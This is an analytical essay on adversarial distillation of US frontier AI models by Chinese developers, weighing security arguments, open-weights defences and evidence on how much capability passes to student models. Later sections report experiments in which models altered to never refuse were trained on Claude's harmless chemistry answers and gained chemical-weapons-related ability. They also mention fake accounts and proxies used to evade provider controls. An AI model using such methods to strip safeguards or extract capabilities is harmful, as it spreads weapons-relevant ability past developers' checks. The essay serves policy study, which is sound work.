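The security camp considers distillation an attack when it is done without permission. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, says "The key distinction is authorization." The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) uses a narrower definition, which covers large-scale extraction that gets around a provider's technical, contractual, identity or geographic controls, but only if the resulting model is for a foreign adversary or a firm under its jurisdiction. A French start-up that used fake accounts for the same kind of extraction would not meet that definition. It would meet the one in *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which depends on the intent to extract capabilities against the provider's terms without investing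 in the research, computing or safety work behind them.

Anthropic thinks a model trained on a closed model's answers is unlikely to keep the closed model's safeguards. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raises the same concern that someone could copy a model's core capabilities without its safety measures.

Publishing a model's weights makes this worse because nobody can recall the copies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote on 27 July 2026 that he worried about biology in particular, because an attacker might need only a capable model and widely available materials, while the defence takes years even if everything goes well. If he is right, the provider's own service is the last place where anybody can refuse a request, and this is the main reason to act there rather than at a later stage.

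The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to preserve its large lead in computing power. In Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Joe Khawam, a lawyer who has proposed sanctions against the Chinese developers, cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. A developer that trains on the answers of American models gets some of the benefit of those chips without owning them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) therefore describes distillation as a way around the controls. Amodei doesn't think distillation can give China a model as good as the best American one, but he thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the lead.

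In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Yusuf Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute told a House committee that the best Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind the best American ones. He argued that independent research would be very unlikely to produce such a steady lag, whereas copying would produce it naturally. He also admitted that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI. SCSP is more cautious and warns that benchmark scores can't be used to separate homegrown progress from distillation.

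Amodei worries less about open weights than about an authoritarian government building the most powerful models and using them for military superiority or repression. He notes that the most dangerous model may be one that developers train in secret and hand only to the Chinese army. That danger is the same whether or not anyone publishes the student model's weights. He opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. So a person can want to stop distillation at the source without wanting to ban open models, although opponents often treat the two positions as one.

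There is also an economic argument. American companies spend billions on training and hope to earn the money back from subscriptions and API fees. Khawam describes the free release of distilled models as a large subsidy to the world's AI users at American developers' expense. If the companies can't recover their costs, they may spend less on the next model, and the United States could lose the lead that the chip controls protect.

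Members of this camp differ on the remedy. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for suspicious traffic, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers and share what they learn with each other. Khawam calls private defences triage. He writes that proxy networks replace banned accounts within hours, and that a developer that gets away with distillation gains a great deal and loses almost nothing. He wants the government to change those incentives through sanctions that start small and escalate, with stated conditions for lifting them. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute similarly argues that one-off lawsuits can't deter companies backed by Beijing. He concedes that real deterrence could endanger thousands of small American businesses that rely on cheap or free models.

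OpenAI's view is harder to classify. According to Mahmood, its February memo also reported distillation attempts from Russia and asked the government to work with industry on best practices for defence. But Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying in July that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness". A few days later the company signed an open letter defending open weights. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

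### Leave an ordinary technique alone

In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert first objects to the phrase "distillation attack". He argues that the real misconduct is hacking, jailbreaking (tricking a model into giving what its developer meant to withhold) and using false identities, and he would call it jailbreaking or abuse. He worries that officials who know the word "distillation" only from accusations will come to treat the whole technique as a crime, although academics and small companies depend on it.

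Lambert gives several examples. Nvidia's Nemotron models draw heavily on Chinese open-weight models. The Olmo models, which Lambert helped to build, were trained on the outputs of both open and closed models. Elon Musk, asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly" and said AI companies generally distil one another. Providers' terms have long forbidden customers to build competing models, but before the Chinese cases Lambert knew of only one prominent case in which a provider had restricted a company's accounts over this.

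It can also be hard to say what counts as distillation. Suppose a developer uses a GPT model to write a first batch of examples and trains a small model on them to turn PDFs into clean text. The small model then processes millions of documents, and the developer trains a new model from scratch on the results. Lambert asks whether the new model is distilled from GPT. Either answer, if written into law, would affect many people who have never opened a fake account.

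People in this camp also think the accusers exaggerate how much distillation contributes. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that it helps Chinese developers but is not crucial to their success. He added that using another model's answers in training is a research problem in itself, since the wrong teacher model can make the student model worse. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, called distillation "a very small factor", according to The Next Web. Lambert also cites the investor Kevin Xu, who suspects that distillation may keep Chinese developers dependent, because they won't learn to lead if they always copy, and that cutting them off could make them stronger in the long run.

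David Sacks, the Trump adviser who accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, now warns of regulatory capture, in which safety rules for open models could end up protecting the largest closed ones from competition. Lambert expects no outright ban, but he does expect legal uncertainty and paperwork that a large company can absorb and a small open-source project can't. If most Chinese open models became unusable in the United States, he thinks replacements would take at least six months to find real users, and that many researchers would have moved on by then. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research".

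The open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), made a broader case and had more than 270 signatories by early August, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. The signatories describe distillation as part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology and improving it. They accept that unlawful extraction is a legitimate concern, but want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for it rather than sweeping limits on the technique. They also accept that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside researchers will find flaws a single company would miss. Amodei wrote that he agreed with much of the letter but not with this argument about defense, because broad access could just as easily help attackers more than defenders.

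Huang makes a similar argument in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), where he calls learning from other AI "fundamental to intelligence". He thinks a world that relied on one closed model would have a single point of failure, and he wants Anthropic to offer Claude Mythos, its restricted model for cybersecurity work, to everyone. He too has an interest in this view, since he says free models will increase demand for the chips that Nvidia sells.

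Chinese officials see the United States as the country seeking to concentrate power. The commerce ministry accuses Washington of wanting a monopoly on computing power, Xinhua reported. On this view, the American argument about chips proves the ministry's case. If distillation is a problem because it lets countries with fewer chips catch up, then the purpose of stopping it is to keep them behind. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, accused Washington of habitually confusing commercial competition with national security. Alongside his remark, Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that nearly 200 US start-ups had asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models. The ministry says it is willing to discuss AI risks with the United States on equal terms.

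### The charge of inconsistency

American AI companies trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking. When Anthropic published its first accusations in February 2026, Musk replied that Anthropic itself was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Anthropic has paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

Techdirt (2026) argues that training on a copyrighted book and training on another model's answers are both kinds of reading, so an AI company that defends the first as learning can't easily call the second theft. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, adds that the leading companies also benefited from open-source software, published research and their own users' data, and that letting them learn from everyone while stopping others from learning from them would concentrate power further.

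Khawam answers the charge in Just Security. He concedes that American developers may have broken websites' terms of service when they collected text, but he distinguishes this from using fraudulent accounts to get past access controls. He also notes that the distillers operate in an adversary country whose army buys commercial AI. His most important point is that the US government's interest in keeping these capabilities out of Chinese military systems doesn't depend on whether Anthropic has behaved well.

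Ryan Fedasiuk, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, draws the opposite lesson from the example of the books. Anthropic paid after writers sued it in an American court, but it has no comparable court in which to make Moonshot pay.

These replies explain why a government might be right to treat the two cases differently. Like Beijing's double-standards argument, the charge is strong against the claim that all distillation is theft but much weaker against a complaint about false identities.

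### Punish the fraud and plan for the copies

Fedasiuk's own proposal, in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), starts from the conclusion that nobody could enforce a ban on distillation. A customer who can read an answer can save it, and a customer who has saved enough answers can train on them. Even if companies could make their models impossible to distil, he thinks this would protect two or three of them at the expense of every other developer.

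He would therefore impose sanctions for industrial-scale fraud, but not for distillation itself. He considers it fair competition to train on the open internet or to distil a model whose owner published it for anyone to use, but not to build networks of fake accounts to copy a competitor's model. He accepts much of the security camp's case about China, including the danger of attackers using Chinese models, but expects that ending covert distillation would slow Chinese progress rather than stop it.

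The proposal depends on proof of an attack, but so far the evidence has come from the companies that say they are victims. Fedasiuk thinks it would be unfair to sanction a foreign firm on its accuser's analysis alone. He wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, or a similar independent office to learn to verify attacks and distinguish them from ordinary training on public data.

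He acknowledges that sanctions can't recall a released model or stop a determined developer from buying access through middlemen in other countries, but they can force the developer to use slower and more expensive channels. He puts the main responsibility for resisting distillation on the American companies, whose APIs he calls "embarrassingly porous". If they want the government to treat their models' answers as strategic assets, he says, they should protect them as such, starting with checks on who their customers are.

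Bahrad Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, also wants to target fraudulent access but is warier of the word "theft". Fedasiuk thinks trade secret law fits, because the secret is the behaviour spread across millions of conversations rather than any single answer. Sokhansanj doubts this, because any legitimate customer could get the same kind of answer. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers were obtaining complete hidden reasoning, but there was no evidence of that. In September Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had done almost exactly this, so by Sokhansanj's own test trade secret law may now fit.

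Sokhansanj also wants policymakers to decide which problem they are trying to solve. If the problem is that foreign competitors are getting access they shouldn't have, companies need to find the fake accounts, and the government can help them share information without breaking antitrust law. If the problem is that dangerous abilities are spreading, the first step is to find out whether distillation contributes much to it. CAISI could study whether distillation materially improves those abilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether existing open models could already provide the same help. Stronger measures could follow if the findings were worrying.

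One reason for this caution is now weaker. Sokhansanj took DeepSeek's small total in Anthropic's February count as a sign that distillation might not matter much, but Anthropic's September total for DeepSeek was far larger.

Other Washington institutes have taken similar positions. The American Action Forum would draw the line at obtaining proprietary capabilities without authorisation. The Center for Data Innovation takes the threat seriously but warns against responses that would also harm the rest of the AI industry.

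Punishing fraud doesn't restrict a model that is already public, so some people would also set conditions on release or use. Amodei wants mandatory testing of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its release. The tests would cover cyber risk, biological risk and alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). He says the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective, and he thinks this may be possible because China has its own reasons to fear AI-made biological weapons. Testers wouldn't need to establish which model, if any, a model was distilled from. Fedasiuk would instead require AI services in the United States to disclose which base model they use and where they process users' data. He also wants the government to support American open-weight models good enough to compete with the Chinese ones.

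The remaining option is to prepare for misuse. The signatories of the open letter want defenders to have access to strong models, and OpenAI's spokesperson also called for giving the most powerful tools to people who defend computer networks. This makes the most sense for cyberattacks, where a defender with the same model can find and fix a flaw before an attacker uses it. It may not work as well in biology because, as Amodei points out, defending against a new virus takes years.

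Targeting fraud may not work either. An essay in Lawfare criticises the enforcement tools that both Khawam and Fedasiuk propose, arguing that tighter controls make Chinese firms more dependent on scarce resources and so push them closer to the government that encourages them to acquire foreign capabilities. A rule about fake accounts would also miss a developer that buys other people's transcripts, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

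### The points in dispute

Five questions separate these positions, and most of them are about facts.

The dispute between the security camp and Lambert and Delangue depends partly on how much capability distillation passes to the student model. If Chinese models owe most of their strength to American teacher models, the security camp can argue that stopping distillation is worth a good deal of disruption. If they owe little, Lambert and Delangue are right that the same measures would hurt American researchers for a small gain. Fedasiuk's case for punishing fraud doesn't depend on the amount, though it would be harder to justify risking Chinese retaliation over a minor effect.

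If distillation transfers dangerous abilities without the safeguards, that would support Amodei's case for both stopping distillation and testing models before release. If it doesn't, the most serious reason for treating a commercial dispute as a security matter would disappear. Sokhansanj raises another possibility, that the abilities do transfer but people could get them from existing open models anyway. That would favour preparing for misuse over pursuing distillers.

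Khawam's sanctions and Fedasiuk's independent verification are both easier to defend if someone other than the provider can check an accusation of distillation by tracing the student model to its teacher. If nobody can, the Chinese complaint about missing evidence is stronger, and so is the case for rules that apply to every capable model regardless of what it was trained on.

The best response depends on whether providers can stop distillation. If they can, it makes sense to stop it at the source, and a company that leaves its service open has less excuse. Lambert thinks fully restricting distillation is almost impossible and that limiting chip sales would achieve far more. The title of Tom Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) makes his view clear. If Lambert and Uren are right, the better options are conditions on release and defences against misuse.

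The three views differ on who is responsible for the result. The security camp blames the developer that used deception, and often the Chinese government as well. Defenders of open models would rather hold people responsible for specific misconduct than restrict the models. Fedasiuk would punish the distiller but also expects the provider to guard its own service. A state that has promised to keep AI from assisting with weapons most needs to know who is responsible. If only the distiller is, the provider state may have kept its promise even when the abilities of its firm's model reappear abroad. If the provider also had a duty to guard its service, the provider state may have to show that it made the firm do so.

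## How much capability passes to the student

Officials who credit distillation with China's recent progress in AI are making two different claims. The September advisory, which CyberScoop quotes, calls the campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the named firms' strategy, which is a claim about what the firms intended. The US official who told Reuters that distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed, as AsiaOne reported, was describing what the firms gained. These can differ, because a firm could build its whole strategy on another company's answers and learn little from them, or learn a lot from a few thousand.

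Anthropic's wording is milder. In February it wrote that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), it wrote that distillation has helped overseas developers keep pace.

Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several. Fedasiuk thinks it explains less than people in Washington would like to believe. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and he considers Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents homegrown.

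Neither side has published the figure that would settle the matter, which is how much worse Kimi K3 or Qwen 3.7 would be if its developer had never trained on an American model's answers.

### Full reasoning against summaries

The closest equivalent from 2026 comes from Anthropic, which trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 tasks taken from real open-source projects, and a model passes a task if its code change makes the project's tests succeed. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a student trained on Claude's full reasoning traces scored 80.4%, and one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%.

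The 8.6-point difference equals 43 tasks. Opus 4.8 scores 88.6%, according to Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8*. The student trained on summaries finished 16.8 points below that, and the student trained on full reasoning traces finished 8.2 points below, roughly half the gap.

It is tempting to read 80.4% as the amount of Claude that got through, but that needs a starting score. 许's account doesn't give one. Nor does it name the student model or say how much data Anthropic used. Three invented starting scores show how much this matters:

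- If the student began at 40%, summaries added almost 32 points and full traces about 40. Claude's answers taught it a great deal either way, and hiding the reasoning withheld only a fifth of the gain.
- If it began at 70%, summaries added less than 2 points and full traces more than 10, so nearly everything it learned came from the reasoning.
- If it began at 75%, training on summaries made it worse.

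All three fit the published pair of scores. The student's identity is also unknown, so readers can't tell whether the result applies to a model as strong as K3, which has less to learn from Claude than a small model does. They also can't compare the experiment with the campaigns Anthropic says it caught without knowing the amount of data.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes flawed tests in the benchmark and benchmark material that has leaked into models' training data. Leaked solutions could raise both students' scores, so the difference between the scores is more reliable than either score alone. That difference could still be skewed if Claude has memorized some of the fixes, because its full traces may pass on more of what it memorized than its summaries do.

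OpenAI ran a similar comparison in November for its *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The students trained on coding and defensive security work, first by supervised fine-tuning and then with a little reinforcement learning. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that students given the exact traces again did better than those given summaries, but gives no scores. The small amount of practice students got through reinforcement learning did not make up for what the summaries left out.

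Two competing companies therefore found an effect in the same direction. Both had an interest in the answer, because they hide their models' reasoning from customers and were measuring how well a summary protects them. The experiments are good evidence that reasoning traces contain something that summaries lose, but poor evidence of how much a Chinese developer has gained in total.

### What R1's students gained

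DeepSeek's R1 paper is almost two years old and its scores are out of date, but it contains a comparison directly relevant to the dispute. DeepSeek trained two copies of the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, in different ways. One went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on its own attempts. The other learned from the 800,000 examples described earlier, without reinforcement learning.

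| Test | Qwen 32B after its own reinforcement learning | Qwen 32B after training on R1's solutions | R1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The copy trained on R1's outputs scored higher on every test than the copy trained with reinforcement learning, by almost 26 points on the competition math problems. In early 2025, a small model gained more from learning from a stronger model than from a long run of its own reinforcement learning.

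Comparing a student with the model it was built from is harder, because the two scores usually come from different companies, each with its own test set-up. Meta reported 50.5% on GPQA Diamond for Llama 3.3 70B, and DeepSeek reported 65.2% for the student it built from that model. Differences in how the companies ran the test may explain some of the gap of about 15 points, but probably not most of it.

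DeepSeek also trained students of different sizes on the same examples. On AIME 2024, the Qwen student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, the 7-billion student 55.5%, the 14-billion student 69.7% and the 32-billion student 72.6%. The range of more than 40 points therefore comes from the students.

A rival that wants the most from distillation can't simply choose the highest-ranked model as its teacher. In June 2025, the OpenThoughts project trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 1.2 million examples, and it scored about 15 points higher on AIME 2025 than DeepSeek's student of the same size. Its teacher was QwQ-32B, a much smaller model than R1. The project had tried both teachers and found that QwQ produced better students, even though R1 itself scored higher on several of the tests.

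DeepSeek called distillation economical and effective, but thought that going beyond the current limits of AI might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. The R1 students were also far smaller than their teacher. Kimi K3 is not a small model catching up with a much larger one, so a 26-point gain in 2025 can't be carried over to it.

### What the exchange counts amount to

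For the models in dispute, the public evidence is mostly a count of requests. In February, Nathan Lambert used Anthropic's count to estimate the number of tokens in Interconnects. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he arrived at 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. He thought that was enough to improve a model meaningfully in post-training, the stages after initial training on ordinary text. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, which he helped build, came to 20 billion tokens, and he considered ten times as much very reasonable.

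He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. But by his own assumption about their length, they come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, and DeepSeek's entire training set for the R1 students was 4.3 billion. He may still be right, since some of the exchanges were grading tasks and questions about censorship, which don't need long answers.

Anthropic's September totals for five developers add up to about 190 million exchanges. The table converts them using Lambert's two figures and a lower one, 5,355 tokens, which is the average length of an example in DeepSeek's own set.

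| Developer | Billions of tokens at 5,355 per exchange | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 809 | 1,510 | 3,775 |
| Moonshot | 123 | 230 | 575 |
| DeepSeek | 65 | 121 | 303 |
| Zhipu | 18 | 34 | 85 |
| Xiaomi | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| All five | 1,017 | 1,899 | 4,748 |

If the assumptions hold, the total is between one and five trillion tokens. The figure from an earlier disclosure, in June, can't be added to it because the periods they cover overlap. The June disclosure attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, according to SCSP, and the September count for Alibaba begins in May.

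Trillions of tokens would be a startling amount, given that V3's entire initial training used 14.8 trillion. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports a much lower figure from the advisory, "billions of tokens". The agencies may have counted something narrower or given a cautious minimum. 许 reports that Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, which makes the larger scale plausible, at least for traffic.

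Traffic overstates the amount of training data, because an agent working on a programming task sends its whole history back to the model with every request. Suppose a session has 50 requests and each adds 1,000 tokens of new text. The first request carries 1,000 tokens and the last carries 50,000, so the average is 25,500, at the top of Lambert's range. The session produces 1.275 million tokens of traffic but only 50,000 tokens of distinct text, and the teacher didn't write all of that text, because some of it is files and error messages. At 1,000 new tokens per exchange, the September total falls from 4.7 trillion to 190 billion.

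That is still more than forty times the size of the set DeepSeek used to train the R1 students. The volume is easily large enough to matter, but it doesn't measure how much capability the students gained.

Lambert writes that much of what developers do with a teacher is use a large number of tokens to turn existing data into a small amount of good data. A million exchanges might become ten thousand training examples. The relayed customer questions that Anthropic counted may never have become training examples. Answers from an unsuitable teacher can also harm the student.

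Lambert expects even a little data from the best model in an area to bring massive improvements when a developer has no training pipeline of its own for that skill. The 2023 imitation study found the same on a small scale. DeepSeek's low count in February was therefore weak evidence that it had gained little, and Alibaba's very high count in September is weak evidence that it gained the most.

### What the developer brings

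How much a student gains depends heavily on its developer's choices, including the choice of base model. For example, the students of DeepSeek-R1 were trained on the same data, but those of different sizes performed very differently.

Reinforcement learning can add a good deal of capability after distillation, or without it. Cognition, the American company behind the coding agent Devin, has twice applied more reinforcement learning to a Kimi model that Moonshot had already trained extensively that way. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built from Kimi K2.7 that scores 42.3% on FrontierCode, Cognition's own programming benchmark, compared with 30.1% for Kimi K2.7 Code. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the same approach raised Kimi K3's score from 44.2% to 50.0%, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's.

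Those gains of 12 and 6 points are roughly the size of the difference between full traces and summaries in Anthropic's experiment, though the benchmarks differ, so only the rough scale is comparable. Using reinforcement learning doesn't rule out a teacher, because another model can write the tasks or grade the attempts. Still, a developer with a good base model and enough chips can use it to gain several points without copying answers.

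A shortage of chips can make distillation more attractive, but distillation can also require a lot of chip time. Lambert thinks a developer short of chips would find it far easier to get access to a forbidden API than to smuggle in tens of thousands of chips and set them up. Olmo 3's developers needed millions of chip hours for synthetic data and got them through research grants.

Anthropic stresses the opposite effect, that extraction at scale itself needs advanced chips. Both can be true, because more chips let a developer make more use of the same answers. The advisory's contrast between a core and a supplement is unhelpful because a supplement can greatly help a developer that already has everything else.

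A student model can surpass its teacher. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of that lead to Anthropic's good distillation from Opus. He thinks it is unlikely, but not impossible, that a Chinese model will overtake the leading American models this way.

### How far behind open-weight models are

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Sebastian Raschka counts the days since a public closed model first matched the open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached in early September. By December Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model,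 Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |

Chinese models have been getting closer to the closed models since R1, but that trend depends on the starting point. Meta's Llama was only 71 days behind in the summer of 2024, before the dispute began. Yusuf Mahmood told Congress that a steady lag of about seven months was a sign of copying, but the lag Raschka measures is neither steady nor seven months long. It also grows by a day for every day that no better open model appears, so K3.1 Pro's lag went from 64 days to 93 although the model had not changed. Raschka can compare only public models, so the lag behind the companies' unreleased models may be longer.

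Other measures give different estimates of the gap. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barry finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. British and American government testers also found K3 far behind in this field, as reported in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Even within one field, the choice of test can make the gap almost vanish. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every generation of models with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its era. In Cognition's scores, Kimi K3 trails Fable 5.1 by about three points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work (88.3% to 91.4%), but by about 34 points on the newer Terminal-Bench 4 (21.5% to 55.8%). Lambert adds that Chinese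 developers' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are.

If the gap really has narrowed, distillation would explain it, because each new American model is a better teacher and its students follow a few months later. Ordinary engineering would explain it too. Chinese developers have improved their designs and reinforcement learning, they read the same published research as everyone else, and a level of capability is easier to reach once somebody has shown that it can be reached. Under either explanation, the followers would arrive a few months late and keep getting better.

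The timing doesn't clearly separate them either. SCSP gives approximate scores from Epoch AI's general capabilities index, on which the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, about 3 points behind in January 2025, and about 9 behind by November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. The agencies allege extraction since at least late 2024, so the gap was at its narrowest only a few months into the period they describe, and then it grew while the alleged extraction continued. This counts somewhat against distillation as the main cause but doesn't rule it out, because extraction may have started before late 2024 and the American models were improving too.

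A sudden loss of access to the teachers would be more informative. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. If Chinese progress depends mainly on that data, the gap should start to widen once developers have used up what they stored. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Its lag was the shortest in Raschka's list, but the model could easily have been trained on answers collected in the summer. Developers can also collect answers from other providers' models. The US government tightened its chip controls in November, so a wider gap in 2027 would have at least two possible causes.

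### With and without the teacher

To measure how much capability passes to the student, a developer would train the same student twice. It would take two copies of its model from just before the teacher's data was added and continue training both with equal computing power, but include the teacher's answers, grades and tasks in only one copy's training. Both copies would then go through the same reinforcement learning and be evaluated on the same new tests, which neither student nor teacher had seen. The difference between their scores would measure the teacher's contribution.

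The comparison has to include reinforcement learning, as some invented scores show. Suppose a model scores 40 at first, 55 with reinforcement learning alone, 60 with distillation alone, and 65 with both. Distillation accounts for 20 of the 25 points gained if it is added first, which makes it look like the main reason for the improvement. It accounts for only 10 if it is added last, which makes it look like one factor among several. The US official and the people who contradicted him could therefore both be describing the same model correctly. The branch without the teacher measures something more definite, which is how good the model would have been without distillation.

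Even then, someone has to decide what the second branch gets instead of Claude's answers. If it gets nothing, the test exaggerates the teacher's contribution, because a developer without Claude would have used its own model's best answers or those of an open-weight model that it could distil freely. Comparing Claude's answers with that substitute would show how much access to the closed model added, and would be the fairest measure of what stopping covert distillation could achieve.

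Moonshot, Alibaba and the other accused developers have the saved models and the data to run this test on the systems in dispute, but little reason to publish a result that might support sanctions. Anthropic or a government body such as CAISI could run an approximate version by training one copy of a published Chinese base model on Claude's answers and another on an open-weight model's answers. This version would not reproduce any company's actual training process, and it could not remove the effect of text from American models that the base model had already learned from on the web. But it would measure how much a strong 2026 student improves from a known starting score.

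## Whether dangerous abilities pass while safeguards stay behind

A weapons-assistance prohibition covers a narrow set of abilities, so a state isn't in breach merely because a student model learned from Claude to write better software. Compliance depends on whether the student has also become more useful to someone who wants to make a weapon or break into a network, and whether it refuses to help. Anthropic claimed in September that dangerous abilities can pass to a student and that Claude's safeguards do not. These claims need separate evidence, because a student could gain the abilities and still refuse to use them, or stop refusing but have few dangerous abilities.

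### Harmful ability from harmless answers

Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either. It argues that general reasoning ability drives performance on nearly every task, so a student model that learns to reason from programming problems improves at other tasks too. If that is right, a provider can't contain dangerous abilities just by blocking dangerous questions. But Anthropic gives no scores, and "little" might mean a handful of exchanges or a few percent of a very large collection.

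*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports scores for chemistry. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, took open-weight models that other people had already altered so that they never refuse, and trained them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to harmless chemistry questions. They had first removed any question about a substance that Claude rated as useful for weapons. They then tested the models on eight tasks connected with chemical weapons.

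They report how much of the gap between student and teacher the training closed. If $W$ is the student's score before training, $F$ its score afterwards and $S$ the teacher's score with its refusals bypassed, then

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{F - W}{S - W}$$

If a teacher is at 4.0 and a student rises from 2.0 to 2.8, the student has recovered 40% of the gap. In the experiment, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B recovered 24.7%.

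The researchers also trained each student on similar amounts of text from two other sources, its own answers and open chemistry textbooks. These helped little and sometimes made the student worse, so neither extra practice nor textbook chemistry explains the gain.

It is still possible that Llama got most of the dangerous knowledge from its initial training on web text, and that Claude's answers taught it to use that knowledge. Those answers came to under ten million tokens, which is little text for learning a science. The larger student closed more of its gap, but this would be expected whether the knowledge came from initial training or from Claude, because a larger model both starts with more knowledge and learns more from each example. If it came from initial training, a developer could try to prevent the problem by keeping hazardous material out of that training. The source matters less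 for the risk from the published file, which is more dangerous after training on Claude's answers in either case.

The scores come from a language model that compared each answer with reference answers. Nobody tested the answers in a laboratory. Human experts agreed with this grader on 88% of the pairs they judged, but when the researchers planted mistakes in good answers, the grader lowered the score only about half the time. An older method, which counts technical keywords, gave the same Llama student 61.5% but detected only about a tenth of the planted mistakes. The 38.8% is the better figure, but it still measures only written answers, some of which may contain errors that would make them fail in practice.

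The gain shrank quickly as the training questions moved away from the subject of the test:

| Subject of Claude's harmless answers | Share of the gap recovered by Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|
| The branch of chemistry closest to the test | 33.7% |
| The same branch, but a different kind of question | 28.6% |
| Biology | 16.9% |
| Another branch of chemistry | 11.2% |
| Another branch, with questions of the same kind as the test | 7.4% |

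This seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that harmful ability can transfer even when the exchanges contain little on the subject, but they could both be true. Kaunismaa and colleagues used a few thousand answers from a 2024 model that did not write long reasoning traces, while the 2026 campaigns collected millions of exchanges and targeted the reasoning itself. A student model might need chemistry answers to learn chemistry, but could learn to check its own work from any hard problem. Until Anthropic publishes its scores, though, the evidence for transfer between closely related subjects is much better than for transfer between distant ones.

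### When the teacher refuses

A closed model that refuses dangerous questions gives a distiller no dangerous answers to copy. To measure how much protection this provides, Kaunismaa and colleagues trained one copy of Llama on harmful answers and another on harmless answers from the closest branch of chemistry. The first recovered 50.9% of the gap and the second 33.7%, so refusals removed about a third of the gain.

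Using a newer teacher more than made up for that third. With harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus, the same Llama model recovered 71.1%. (The top of the scale is still Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, so this doesn't mean the student got 71% of the way to Opus.)

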